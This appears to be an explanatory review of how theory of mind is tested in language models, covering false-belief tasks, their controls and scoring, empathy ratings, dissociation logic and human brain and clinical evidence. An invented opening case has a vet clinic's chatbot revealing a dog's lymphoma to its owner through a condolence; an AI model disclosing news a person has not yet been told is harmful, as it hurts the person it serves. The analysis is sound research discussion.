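# Theory of mind in language models: how belief-tracking is measured and whether it can be separated from empathetic response quality

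## What are belief-tracking and empathetic response quality?

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, know, want or feel, and to use this to explain and predict their behaviour. Psychologists have tested it in people and other animals for decades, and in the 2020s researchers began giving similar tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In a mostly separate line of research, people or other models rate how caring and understanding a chatbot's replies sound. Treating a high score on either measure as a sign that a model "understands people" is risky, as an invented case shows.

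A woman who can't sleep writes to her vet clinic's chatbot late at night. The clinic, which is closed until morning, left her a message asking her to call about her dog's test results. The chatbot has access to the dog's file, which records a lymphoma. It replies, "I'm so sorry about Biscuit's lymphoma. Hearing news like that is heartbreaking, and whatever you're feeling tonight is completely valid." The tone is kind, but nobody had told her the diagnosis, and she learns it from this condolence.

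Suppose the reply to the same message had instead been, "You don't have the result yet. The vet will explain it when you call. The clinic opens at eight." This reply is exactly right about what she knows, but it offers her no comfort as she lies awake.

The condolence fails at belief-tracking, which means keeping a record of what each person knows or believes, separate from what is true. The curt answer fails on empathetic response quality, which is how well a written reply conveys care and understanding, as scored by people or by a model. A reply can therefore show one without the other, but it is much harder to determine whether they are separate abilities inside a model.

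### Theory of mind and the place of belief in it

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who worked with a chimpanzee named Sarah. They showed her short videotapes of a human actor struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach, and then offered her two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. They favoured the explanation that Sarah attributed to the actor both a purpose (he wants the bananas) and some knowledge (he knows how to get them). They called such a system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe these states directly and the system can be used to predict behaviour.

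Premack and Woodruff also considered a rival explanation, which they called empathy, in which Sarah puts herself in the actor's place and picks what she would do there. They thought the two explanations were "in part identical", since both begin with Sarah grasping the actor's purpose, but under empathy she infers nothing about what the actor knows. They also proposed a way to tell the two apart. If Sarah's choices change depending on who the actor is, empathy in this sense can't fully explain them.

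Their "empathy" is a kind of simulation and has little to do with kindness, but the distinction they drew is useful. Someone can grasp what a person wants, and even what is upsetting them, without keeping track of what that person knows. The clinic's condolence is an example.

Researchers use the term "theory of mind" loosely. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque and colleagues (2024) surveyed a panel of experts and found two definitions. One is the broad ability to attribute mental states. The other is the specific hypothesis that people do this by applying everyday psychological principles. They recommend "mentalizing" for the ability. Some researchers also limit theory of mind to beliefs and intentions, excluding feelings, as the review *Mentalising and depression* notes. Work on language models mostly uses the broad sense and includes feelings.

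The standard test of belief-tracking is the false-belief task, in which a character misses a change in the world and the right answer matches the character's outdated belief. A true-belief control is a matched version in which the character sees the change, so the right answer matches reality.

### Which kinds of empathy can anyone score?

Psychologists usually divide empathy into cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person thinks or feels, and affective empathy, which is sharing or being moved by those feelings. *Convergent Neural Correlates of Empathy and Anxiety During Socioemotional Processing* describes the contrast as "I understand what you feel" versus "I feel what you feel".

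Cognitive empathy overlaps heavily with theory of mind. *Dopamine D4 receptor polymorphism and sex interact to predict children's affective knowledge* notes that some researchers define cognitive empathy as "affective theory of mind", the ability to represent other people's emotional states. A study that finds theory of mind and empathy are correlated may therefore have measured emotion recognition twice under two names, without measuring belief-tracking.

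The empathy that a text expresses is also a separate concept. In people, it can differ from the empathy they feel. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) found in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* that participants' self-reported empathy was unrelated to how well they communicated it.

Researchers can score a language model's cognitive empathy with questions that have a right answer, such as what a character in a story feels and why. They can score its expressed empathy by having people rate its replies, or by using an AI judge, a language model that scores other models' replies. Neither method can measure affective empathy. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) gave standardized psychological tests to several models and reported strong cognitive empathy, but affective empathy significantly below that of human participants. Such tests only record what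 a model writes about feeling, so a high or low score is weak evidence of whether the model feels anything. The term "empathetic response quality" therefore does not imply inner feeling.

Terms are not used consistently in this literature. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) defines affective empathy as generating an appropriate response, which most other authors would call expressed empathy. EPITOME, a widely used scheme, codes replies for emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations (questions that invite the person to say more). The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) maps emotional reactions onto affective empathy and interpretations onto cognitive empathy, though coders see only wording in both cases. An unrelated set of theory-of-mind tests is also named EPITOME.

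### How a language model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "bat" loses its animal associations if "baseball" came before it. Each layer has several attention heads that perform this operation in parallel, each with its own learned rule for which earlier tokens to draw on. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

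Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In one common form, people mark which outputs they prefer, and the training makes similar outputs more likely, regardless of why people preferred them.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. Bollepally and colleagues ran descriptions of emotional situations through a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, recorded the activity at each layer, and trained probes to identify which of ten emotions each description was about. The best probe got 63.6% right on descriptions it had not seen, compared with 10% for guessing. However, a probe's score means little without a baseline for how well the words alone predict the emotion. A classifier that saw only the words of the text, weighted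 by how distinctive they were, reached 54.6%, so using the model's internal activity added nine points.

Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is there, and the model might make no use of it. Steering goes further: researchers change the model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity while it runs. To find a direction for anger, say, they can average the activity over angry descriptions and subtract the average over all descriptions. If adding the result changes the replies in the expected way, the direction has some causal grip on behaviour. (Bollepally and colleagues computed directions like this but used them for measurement, not steering.)

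### What a score is evidence of

Belief-tracking and empathetic skill are constructs, meaning abilities or traits that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from test scores. The inference can be wrong. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, compare the problem to testing whether a system has learned to multiply. A system that looks up every answer in a stored table can give the same outputs as one that carries out the procedure. They argue that disagreements about whether models "have" theory of mind are often about whether a model only has to match human answers or also has to reach them through similar computations.

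Psychologists check a construct by comparing scores across tests. Convergent validity is evidence that different tests of the same construct agree. For example, a model that does well on false-belief stories should also do well when it has to pick out beliefs from a long conversation. Discriminant validity is evidence that tests of different constructs agree no more than theory allows. If false-belief scores predicted empathy ratings as well as they predicted other false-belief scores, there would be little reason to treat belief-tracking and empathetic response quality as separate abilities.

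Scores on two tests can also agree because the tests share a format or judge, rather than because they measure a shared ability. This effect is called method variance. Suppose one AI judge grades both a model's explanations of beliefs and its supportive replies, and favours long answers. Wordy models will then score well on both, making the two abilities look more closely linked than they are.

### Single and double dissociation

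Researchers can test whether two abilities are distinct by measuring how they correlate, or by changing something and seeing whether both are affected. In a dissociation, one ability changes or fails while the other does not. The dissociation is double if the reverse case is also found.

The logic comes from the study of brain injury. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) sets out the classic example. After surgery, the patient HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, but his short-term memory was intact. This was consistent with the dominant theory of the 1960s, which held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. On that account, HM had lost only the later stage. The theory also implied that nobody could lose short-term memory and still form long-term memories. But another patient, KF, could repeat back only the first of two digits and yet learned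 new material normally. Support then shifted to theories with a second route into long-term memory.

HM's case on its own was weak evidence for separate systems. The usual reason is that the impaired task may just be harder than the spared one. Davies quotes an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't show that the brain has a separate system for each, because rare words are harder to read. Similarly, if fine-tuning lowered a model's false-belief accuracy from 90% to 70% but left its empathy ratings unchanged, the two abilities might be separate. But the training might instead have done a little general damage, which showed up only on the false-belief questions because they are more demanding than supportive replies.

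The reverse case helps, but only if it has the right form. The scores below are invented.

| | Belief questions (% right) | Empathy rating (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 70 |
| Model B | 10 | 30 |
| Model C | 90 | 40 |
| Model D | 60 | 80 |

Model A beats model B on both the belief and empathy tests. A single shared ability would explain their scores, even though A does better on belief than on empathy and B does the opposite, which looks like a double dissociation. This explanation requires belief scores to stay high at first and then collapse as the ability decreases, while empathy ratings decline steadily. Models C and D each beat the other on one test, and a single ability that helps on both tests can't produce that pattern. This pattern is Shallice's criterion, which is practical for language models because it only compares scores on the same test. There is no common scale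 for comparing 95% on belief questions with an empathy rating of 70.

Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, state the general principle that if one measure rises across conditions while another falls, the two can't both be increasing functions of a single source. A single source could still explain the pattern if it raised one measure and lowered the other. For example, a single setting that pushed a model towards reassurance at the expense of accuracy could raise its empathy ratings and lower its belief scores, producing the C and D pattern. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, had already warned that single processes can mimic double dissociations. They proposed looking for a reversed association, in which the two scores rise together over some conditions and move in opposite directions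 over others. Neither a shared ability nor a trade-off could produce both patterns alone, so a reversed association requires more than one process. Finding one takes at least three conditions, whereas a double dissociation needs only two.

Even a clean result does not show what the separate parts are. Davies views double dissociation as an inference to the best explanation, not a proof, because two tasks can share most of their mechanisms and still fail independently. In language models, researchers can at least examine these mechanisms. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, traced the internal components that five models use for grammar and for arithmetic, and found the two sets largely separate.

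### Two opposed expectations

Some designers build systems on the expectation that responding well to a person requires understanding them. *PsyProbe* (2026) describes a counselling chatbot that first writes down the user's apparent beliefs and desires, then selects the likely intent behind the message, and only then plans a reply. *Large Language Models as Theory of Mind Aware Generative Agents* (2025) uses empathetic dialogue as a test, on the assumption that it depends closely on modelling the other person's mental states. These design choices are plausible, but they are not evidence that replies get worse without the extra step of modelling mental states.

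The opposite expectation is that caring language is a learned style that needs little understanding. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) supports this view. The study labelled the moves in 3,265 supportive replies from six models and 1,290 written by people. In the first sample, 83–90% of the model replies fitted one template, which starts by paraphrasing the person's message and validating their feelings, then gives advice and information. Human replies varied much more. The models also rarely asked questions, the obvious way to find out what somebody knows. Depending on the model, only about 1% to 11% of replies in that sample contained a question meant to understand the person better.

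Using a template doesn't rule out understanding, since something still has to fill the slots. A paraphrase has to get the person's message right, but it can do that and still miss what the person believes and hasn't said. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) has the same ambiguity. Its instructions for making replies warmer require a change to "only your communication style" but also empathy "specific to the user's situation", which is hard to achieve through style alone.

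Both expectations allow for the curt but accurate reply to the dog's owner, because understanding isn't sufficient for a good response under either one. They differ on the condolence. If understanding is necessary, replies like the condolence should be rare among highly rated ones, just as the old theory of memory ruled out a case like KF's. If caring language is mostly style, such replies should be common, and raters should like them. They are hard to count, though, because a rater who sees only the owner's message and the chatbot's reply can't tell that the owner hadn't yet heard the diagnosis.

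## Are understanding beliefs and responding with empathy separate in people?

In people, working out what someone believes seems to be largely separate from sharing what they feel. Most of the evidence comes from brain scans and from clinical groups who appear to have trouble with only one of the two. This evidence doesn't settle whether understanding beliefs is separate from responding well, because Kumar and colleagues found that how empathic people say they are doesn't predict how well they express empathy.

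### Two routes in the brain

Kanske, Böckler and Singer (2015), in *Models, Mechanisms and Moderators Dissociating Empathy and Theory of Mind*, argue that there are two routes to understanding other people. They use "empathy" only for affective empathy in which the feeling matches the other person's. To locate it in the brain, researchers scanned volunteers while they received painful stimulation and while they watched someone else receive it. Both experiences activated the anterior insula, which lies folded inside the side of the brain, and part of the cingulate cortex, which lies on the inner surface of each hemisphere.

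Researchers studied how people understand beliefs using false-belief stories. In one, a boy thinks his bike is in the garden, but his mother has put it in the garage. Some comparison stories are about physical change, such as a map that has gone out of date. Readers have to keep an outdated description in mind in both cases, but it is somebody's belief only in the bike story. Across many kinds of theory-of-mind task, the most consistent brain activity was in the temporoparietal junction, above and behind the ear, and the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

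Real conversations often call for both abilities at once, so the same group designed a test, EmpaToM, that varies them independently. Participants watch short videos of people describing upsetting or neutral events in their lives. Within each kind, some videos require the viewer to infer what the speaker is thinking, while others require only factual reasoning. After each video, participants rate how they themselves feel, then answer a multiple-choice question. The two networks were still separable. Participants' empathy ratings correlated only with activity in the empathy network, and their theory-of-mind scores only with activity in the theory-of-mind network.

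Two brain networks could still be equally strong in the same people. Kanske, Böckler and colleagues (2016), in *Are strong empathizers better mentalizers?*, tested this in 178 adults and found a correlation of −0.12 between empathy ratings and theory-of-mind performance, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggests good discriminant validity, but the theory-of-mind score also correlated at only 0.17 with a test of a supposedly related ability, setting aside one's own view of a scene. (Two empathy measures agreed better, at 0.36.) A noisy or narrow test won't correlate strongly with anything, so this low correlation makes the lack of a link with empathy less informative.

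Studies using other methods do find a link. The 2016 paper discusses a smaller study by Lockwood and colleagues that found a moderate correlation between interpreting animated shapes that act out social scenes and responding emotionally to faces, possibly because the animations themselves evoke feelings. Questionnaires also show a link, in that people who describe themselves as empathic tend to say they're good at taking others' perspectives. That could be method variance, since both answers come from the same person's self-image.

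A strong emotional reaction can apparently make it harder to work out what someone is thinking, even though strong empathizers aren't worse at this in general. Kanske and colleagues used statistical models of how the brain networks for empathy and theory of mind influence each other, and found that activity in the insula dampened activity in the temporoparietal junction during upsetting videos. This happened only in the half of participants whose theory-of-mind performance suffered most after these videos.

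### Inferring a feeling is different from sharing it

These studies compare inferring a belief with sharing a feeling. Nobody can score language models on sharing feelings, so a closer comparison for them is between inferring a belief and inferring an emotion. The brain evidence on that comparison is more mixed.

Corradi-Dell'Acqua, Ronchi and colleagues studied stroke patients in *Deficits in cognitive and affective theory of mind* (2020), using short stories that the group had first tried on 46 healthy volunteers in a 2014 scanning study. Each story led to a question about a character's belief, emotion or pain, or about an outdated photograph or map. In the healthy volunteers, questions about beliefs and emotions produced very similar fine-grained patterns of activity around the temporoparietal junction, but questions about pain did not produce a similar pattern. Beliefs and emotions produced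 distinct patterns in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which is further forward.

This is consistent with the two-route account. Someone can infer that a friend is sad without feeling sad, and the inference may use some of the same brain areas as inferring a belief. So evidence that belief reasoning is separate from sharing an emotion doesn't by itself show that it is separate from understanding one.

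The 2020 study asked whether brain damage could affect one kind of inference and spare the other. It compared 40 patients with 24 healthy controls, using 12 stories of each kind with two possible answers each, so guessing would give about 50%. Four patients show how varied the results were (percentages correct):

| Patient | Photographs | Beliefs | Emotions | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M.S. | 100 | 100 | 67 | 83 |
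| P.A. | 83 | 58 | 83 | 83 |
| C.C. | 83 | 50 | 42 | 83 |
| V.T. | 92 | 50 | 58 | 100 |

M.S. had trouble with emotions but not with beliefs. P.A. seems to show the reverse, but the gap is only three stories out of twelve, and the statistical tests didn't support a selective deficit. C.C. and V.T. had trouble with both beliefs and emotions, but not with photographs or pain. The individual cases therefore don't establish a double dissociation.

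The group's main result, from an analysis of all 40 patients, was that poor belief scores were associated with disrupted connections to the dorsal prefrontal cortex, and poor emotion scores with disrupted connections to the left anterior insula. Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this "a striking dissociation", but the evidence has weaknesses. An injury can affect distant regions connected to the damaged one, and the group estimated which regions those were likely to be from scans of 92 healthy people. Hardly any patients had direct damage at the key sites. The emotion result disappeared when the group controlled for belief scores, and few patients had damage affecting the temporoparietal junction, where the healthy volunteers had shown the overlap.

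They also suggest that the prefrontal cortex may contribute by suppressing one's own point of view. In a typical false-belief story, the reader knows where the object really is and has to ignore that knowledge. This step was missing from the vet clinic's condolence, which was written as if the owner knew a fact in the dog's file. If this is right, belief tasks may differ from emotion tasks partly because they require more of this suppression, rather than because the brain treats beliefs as a special subject.

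A much larger synthesis, *Towards a Hierarchical Model of Social Cognition* by Schurz, Radua and colleagues, found both overlap and separation. It grouped eleven kinds of task by how similar their brain activity was. False-belief tasks fell into a "cognitive" group, and watching or sharing pain and emotion fell into an "affective" one. An intermediate group included reasoning about emotions in a situation. Its activity map correlated at 0.80 with the cognitive map and 0.76 with the affective map, while the cognitive and affective maps correlated with each other at only 0.46.

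Supporting someone in distress probably belongs mostly in that middle group. *The interplay of neural networks enabling social interaction* describes a test for such cases. In it, a man recalls his partner telling him she is pregnant, something they had always wished for, "and all I can think of is that I just lost my job". A listener who misses his worry about supporting a family has little reason to feel for him. Empathy depends on understanding here, even if the two abilities are separable elsewhere.

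### Autism and psychopathy

The usual clinical argument for separating the two, summarised in a 2015 review by Kanske and colleagues, compares autism with psychopathy. Autistic children pass false-belief tasks later than other children, even after researchers control for language ability, and some autistic adults still struggle with more realistic tests. But their empathic responding seems intact once researchers account for alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. People with psychopathy do well on tests of inferring beliefs and emotions but respond much less to others' feelings. Lockwood and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in the general population, where autistic traits were associated with weaker perspective-taking and psychopathic traits with weaker empathy.

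If both halves hold, this is a double dissociation. Both have problems.

The alexithymia finding supports the dissociation because it suggests that when autistic people show reduced empathy, the cause is a separate trait that often accompanies autism. But it also means that the dissociation appears clearly only after a statistical adjustment, and that a diagnosis is a poor stand-in for damage to one ability, since two autistic people may differ a lot in how readily they identify their own feelings.

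The supposed theory-of-mind deficit in autistic people is also uncertain. *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks* compared autistic adults with a sample of 462 non-autistic people and found that false-belief stories activated much the same regions in both. Similar activity doesn't guarantee similar performance, and autistic adults may reach the answer with more effort, since some earlier studies reported unusually high activity in them. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with any account in which the belief-reasoning network itself is impaired. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, go further and reject the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind, partly because they doubt the tests behind it.

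Kanske and colleagues note in the 2016 paper that the reduced response in psychopathy appears when nobody explicitly encourages participants to empathize. That sounds more like a weak inclination to empathize than an inability to do so. A test of what people do unprompted can fail to distinguish the two, which seems to me the most serious problem with the pair.

### Human theory-of-mind tests barely agree

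All of this assumes that theory-of-mind tests measure a single ability. Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave a range of tests to preschoolers, school-aged children and adults, and found minimal correlations among the tests at every age. Navarro (2022), in *What is theory of mind?*, cites this result alongside Quesque and Rossetti (2020) as evidence that the tests don't measure a single ability, and suggests they may partly measure general cognitive ability.

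Two of the best-known theory-of-mind tests correlate weakly, if at all. In Strange Stories, people explain why a character said something that isn't literally true, such as a joke or a lie. In Reading the Mind in the Eyes, they look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes the person's state of mind. Gernsbacher and Yergeau report an average correlation of 0.089 between the two tests across 27 samples, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

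*Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults* found a higher correlation, 0.42, between these tests in a pooled group of 89 children and adults. But Eyes scores also correlated at 0.35 with control stories about physical events, which don't require mind-reading, so age and general ability could account for much of the correlation between the tests.

Tests can correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing. Yeung, Apperly and Devine (2023), in *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind*, reviewed 273 studies using 75 measures and found that ceiling effects were common and evidence of reliability was scarce. When nearly everyone scores close to the maximum, scores vary little, which can hide a correlation. Schurz and colleagues describe a study in which scores on the Strange Stories and animated shapes tests were unrelated among non-autistic adults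 but correlated once the researchers added autistic adults and widened the range of scores.

*Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?*, a blog reply to Gernsbacher and Yergeau, argues that theory of mind tests can be valid without agreeing with one another, because they may capture different aspects of the difficulties in autism. This is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up on a single score for theory of mind. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* reports growing agreement that the concept is too vague and that researchers should break it into components and match tests to each one.

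The Eyes test was presented by its designers as an advanced test of theory of mind, but in the synthesis by Schurz and colleagues, brain activity during the test grouped with activity during affective tasks, such as watching other people's emotions. They also cite Oakley and colleagues (2016), who found that scores depended more on alexithymia than on autism. These findings suggest that the test measures emotion recognition as well as theory of mind, or instead of it. Recognising emotions still counts as theory of mind in the broad sense, but a high score is not evidence that a person can track a false belief.

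### Understanding and helping in children

Studies of children's helpfulness come closer to measuring behaviour that benefits someone. Kanske and colleagues cite a longitudinal study by Caputi and colleagues (2012), which found that children with better theory of mind later behaved more helpfully and, as a result, got on better with classmates. Yeung and colleagues list a 2016 meta-analysis by Imuta and colleagues among the work connecting theory of mind with social outcomes. Understanding what somebody needs plausibly makes it easier to help them, but the link could also arise because verbally able children do well on theory-of-mind tests and get on well with others.

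The link between sharing feelings and helping is less straightforward. Someone who takes on another person's distress may withdraw to escape it. Kanske, Böckler and Singer distinguish this shared distress from compassion, which is warmth and concern *for* the person, and cite experiments in which compassion training increased helping. A caring reply seems to require compassion and some understanding of the situation more than shared distress. So even in people, "empathy" in the brain-imaging sense of sharing feelings is an imperfect guide to who will respond well.

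### What carries over to language models

The anatomical evidence from people doesn't apply to language models, which have no insula or temporoparietal junction. The separation in people also depends heavily on shared feeling, which researchers can't measure in a model. There are no patients to compare, and training a model is not much like a child learning to understand beliefs and emotions. Models might separate understanding beliefs from responding with empathy more sharply than people do, or not at all.

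The experimental designs are more useful. EmpaToM varies emotion and belief independently, which would also work with text. Outdated-photograph stories would work too, and they help distinguish trouble with beliefs from trouble with outdated information in general. The history of the Eyes test is a reason to check the questions in a "theory of mind" benchmark before comparing it with anything else.

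Researchers can also copy a model, alter one copy, and give both the same questions, which they can't do with a person. The stroke study had no scores from before the strokes, and it had to estimate the wider effects of the damage from other people's brains. In 2015, Kanske, Böckler and Singer still listed as unanswered whether training people in empathy would leave their theory of mind unchanged, and vice versa. With fine-tuning, researchers can test both directions in a model, from the same starting point and as many times as needed. But fine-tuning doesn't cleanly isolate one ability, because training a model to sound warmer can change many other things about it at once.

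## How do researchers test whether a model tracks a false belief?

Researchers usually give the model a short story in which a character misses something, then ask what the character thinks or will do. According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), most studies of theory of mind in machines use false-belief tests, usually adapted from two that psychologists designed for children in the 1980s. A model can answer the basic item correctly without tracking the character's belief, so later designs add controls, stricter scoring and more realistic settings.

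### One story and its controls

The better known of the two is the unexpected transfer task, or Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look when she comes back? Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, used new stories with the same structure. One of them has four steps:

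1. John puts the cat in a basket, so he believes it is there.
2. John leaves for school and can't see what happens next.
3. Mark moves the cat to a box.
4. John comes home and wants to play with the cat. The model has to continue the sentence "John will look for the cat in the".

The right continuation is "basket". But a model that didn't track Mark's move would also write "basket", and so would one that always picks the first container in the story. Researchers use extra questions and altered versions of the story to detect these errors.

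| Question or version | Right answer | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Reality question: where is the cat now? | Box | Overlooking the move, so that "basket" is right only by accident |
| Memory question: where did John put the cat? | Basket | Losing track of the start of the story, which can look like a failure to track belief |
| True-belief control: John watches Mark move the cat, then looks for it | Box | Assuming that the character is always wrong, or always picking the first container |
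| Reversed story: the cat starts in the box and Mark moves it to the basket | Box | Preferring one word, perhaps because cats like boxes |

The memory question is less useful for testing a model than a child because the model has the whole story in its input. A model's wrong answer more likely comes from misreading the story than from forgetting how it began. Kosinski's tasks include a reality question but no memory question.

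Researchers build true-belief controls in several ways. Besides letting John watch, Kosinski had Mark phone John to tell him about the move, or had Mark play with the cat and put it back in the basket. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) had the second character move a different object. The right answer is then still the original place, so a model that just names the last place in the story gets it wrong.

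Because a model keeps no memory of earlier runs, Kosinski could also reveal the story one sentence at a time and repeat the questions after each sentence. Once John had put the cat in the basket, GPT-4 almost always answered that he would look for it there. After Mark moved the cat to the box, GPT-4 still almost always answered that John would look in the basket, but correctly placed the cat in the box.

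The other children's test is the unexpected contents task. In Kosinski's version, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but doesn't look inside, and the model has to predict what she tells a friend she has found. Sam's false belief comes from a misleading label, not a missed event, so there is no earlier location to remember. In the true-belief controls, Sam opens the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what is inside. The stories mention "popcorn" and "chocolate" equally often, so a model can't find the answer by counting words.

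### Two ways to score an answer

One approach is to fix the possible answers in advance and compare how likely the model is to give each one. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, did this with true-or-false statements about stories. They added up the probabilities of "True", "true" and "TRUE", did the same for the three forms of "false", and calculated

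$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{T}{T+F}$$

where T and F are the two totals. If a model gives 40% to the forms of "true", 10% to the forms of "false" and the rest to other words, P(true) is 80%. Any value above 50% counts as an answer of "true".

This method needs no human judge, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which is why Street and colleagues couldn't test Google's Gemini. It also works better for models that answer immediately than for those that write out their reasoning first.

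Kosinski used a simpler method. He let the model continue the sentence and checked the first word. For some stories, he ran the same prompt 1,000 times to see how often each answer came up. In the control where Sam looks inside the bag, GPT-4 had her report popcorn 88.5% of the time and chocolate 11.5%. The usual scoring marks this result as "correct" and doesn't show the variation.

Fixed answer choices can introduce biases. In the tests by Street and colleagues, LaMDA, an older Google model, answered "true" to every statement and so scored 50%. PaLM, another Google model, chose "true" 73% of the time when "true" came first but 47% when "false" came first. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reused Kosinski's stories with a choice between two answers, which makes scoring easy but also shows the model the plausible answers.

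Alternatively, researchers let the model write freely and grade the text. Strachan and colleagues had five experimenters code the answers from people and models. On the answers that two of them coded, initial agreement was over 95% overall and over 88% in the worst case. Automatic grading is faster but cruder. In *FANToM*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) used software to measure whether a reply was closer in meaning to a right or a wrong reference answer. Nonsensical replies were sometimes closer to the right one, so they also measured word overlap.

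The two approaches can give different results for the same model. Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on stories about a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realizing it. In one, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 often answered that the story didn't make this clear, which the researchers scored as wrong. When they asked instead whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right.

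So the low score on the original question came mostly from GPT-4's reluctance to commit to an answer. Comparing only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" would probably have hidden that reluctance and given GPT-4 a much higher score. Neither score is the only correct one, because a chatbot that can work out what someone probably doesn't know may still say the wrong thing to them if it doesn't act on it.

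### How much controls change the results

Kosinski's full battery has 40 tasks, half of each type. Each task consists of a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and reversed versions of all four. Every story comes with a belief prompt and a reality prompt, so a task has 16 prompts. A model solves a task only if it gets all 16 right. A model choosing at random between two words would solve a task about once in 65,000 attempts.

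The controls made a large difference. GPT-3-davinci-003, a 2022 model, solved 90% of the original tasks, 60% after Kosinski revised the stories in response to reviewers, and 20% once it also had to pass the true-belief controls. GPT-4 fell from 95% to 75% over the same changes, scoring 90% on the contents tasks and 60% on the transfer tasks in the final version. Kosinski compared GPT-4's overall score with the average for six-year-olds across 178 earlier studies. Studies of children typically use more lenient scoring, so this comparison, if anything, understates GPT-4's performance.

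Kosinski also found that scores on the two types of task correlated at 0.98 across the 11 models, and took this as a sign that one ability drives both. I don't think the correlation shows much, because almost any two language tests would correlate strongly across models ranging from GPT-1, released in 2018, to GPT-4. Larger and newer models do better on most tests, and more than half of these 11 solved no tasks. For the same reason, a correlation between belief scores and empathy ratings across very different models would be weak evidence that the two depend on a shared ability.

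Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) replied to Kosinski in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* They argued that researchers should also test other explanations, such as learned associations, as they do in studies of animals. Other researchers found that small changes to the stories could make models fail.

*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduced BigToM, a benchmark that applies controls on a larger scale. The researchers wrote a template for the causal structure of a story and had GPT-4 fill it in 200 times. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The researchers made 25 versions of each story, or 5,000 items in total, by varying whether the character sees the change, what the character does next and the question posed to the model. They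 credited a model with a false-belief answer only if it also passed the matching true-belief version.

GPT-4 passed both the true-belief and false-belief versions of 97% of stories when it had to infer Noor's belief from what she had seen, and 79% when it had to predict her action. It did much worse when it had to infer her belief from her action, passing both versions of only 40% of stories. On that task, it got 86% of the true-belief versions and 53% of the false-belief versions right.

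Those figures imply that GPT-4 got exactly one of the two questions right in about 59% of pairs. Since both questions offered the same two answers, it must have given the same answer to both in those pairs, even though the character's action pointed to a different belief in each. The separate scores of 86% and 53% don't show this. People also found the backward questions hard, partly because an action often doesn't make clear what the character has noticed. They scored 82% on true beliefs and 72% on false ones.

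GPT-4 wrote the stories it was tested on, which looks circular. To check for this, Gandhi and colleagues had another model, Claude 2, write a set. GPT-4 scored about as well on that set as on its own, and better than Claude 2 did.

### Comparing models with people

Strachan and colleagues gave five tests to GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5, Meta's LLaMA2-70B and 250 people. The tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas and the Strange Stories. About 50 people took each test, and the researchers ran each model on each test 15 times. They wrote new items for all the published tests in case the originals were in the models' training data.

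All three models and nearly all the people got the false-belief items right. Because of this ceiling effect, the classic false-belief task was already too easy in 2023 to help explain why one model's replies are more empathetic than another's.

The faux pas results differed more, and they are a reason for caution when looking for a double dissociation. LLaMA2-70B did worse than people on irony, hints and the Strange Stories, while GPT-4 did better than people on all three. On faux pas, LLaMA2-70B did better than people and GPT-4 did worse. Each model therefore beat the other on something, a pattern that a single shared ability can't produce.

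The gap between the two models' faux pas scores didn't come from separate abilities for understanding people. GPT-4's results on the reworded question showed that it had avoided committing to an answer, while LLaMA2-70B seemed to have the opposite bias. In every original faux pas story, the speaker doesn't know the crucial fact, so a model that always attributes ignorance gets a perfect score.

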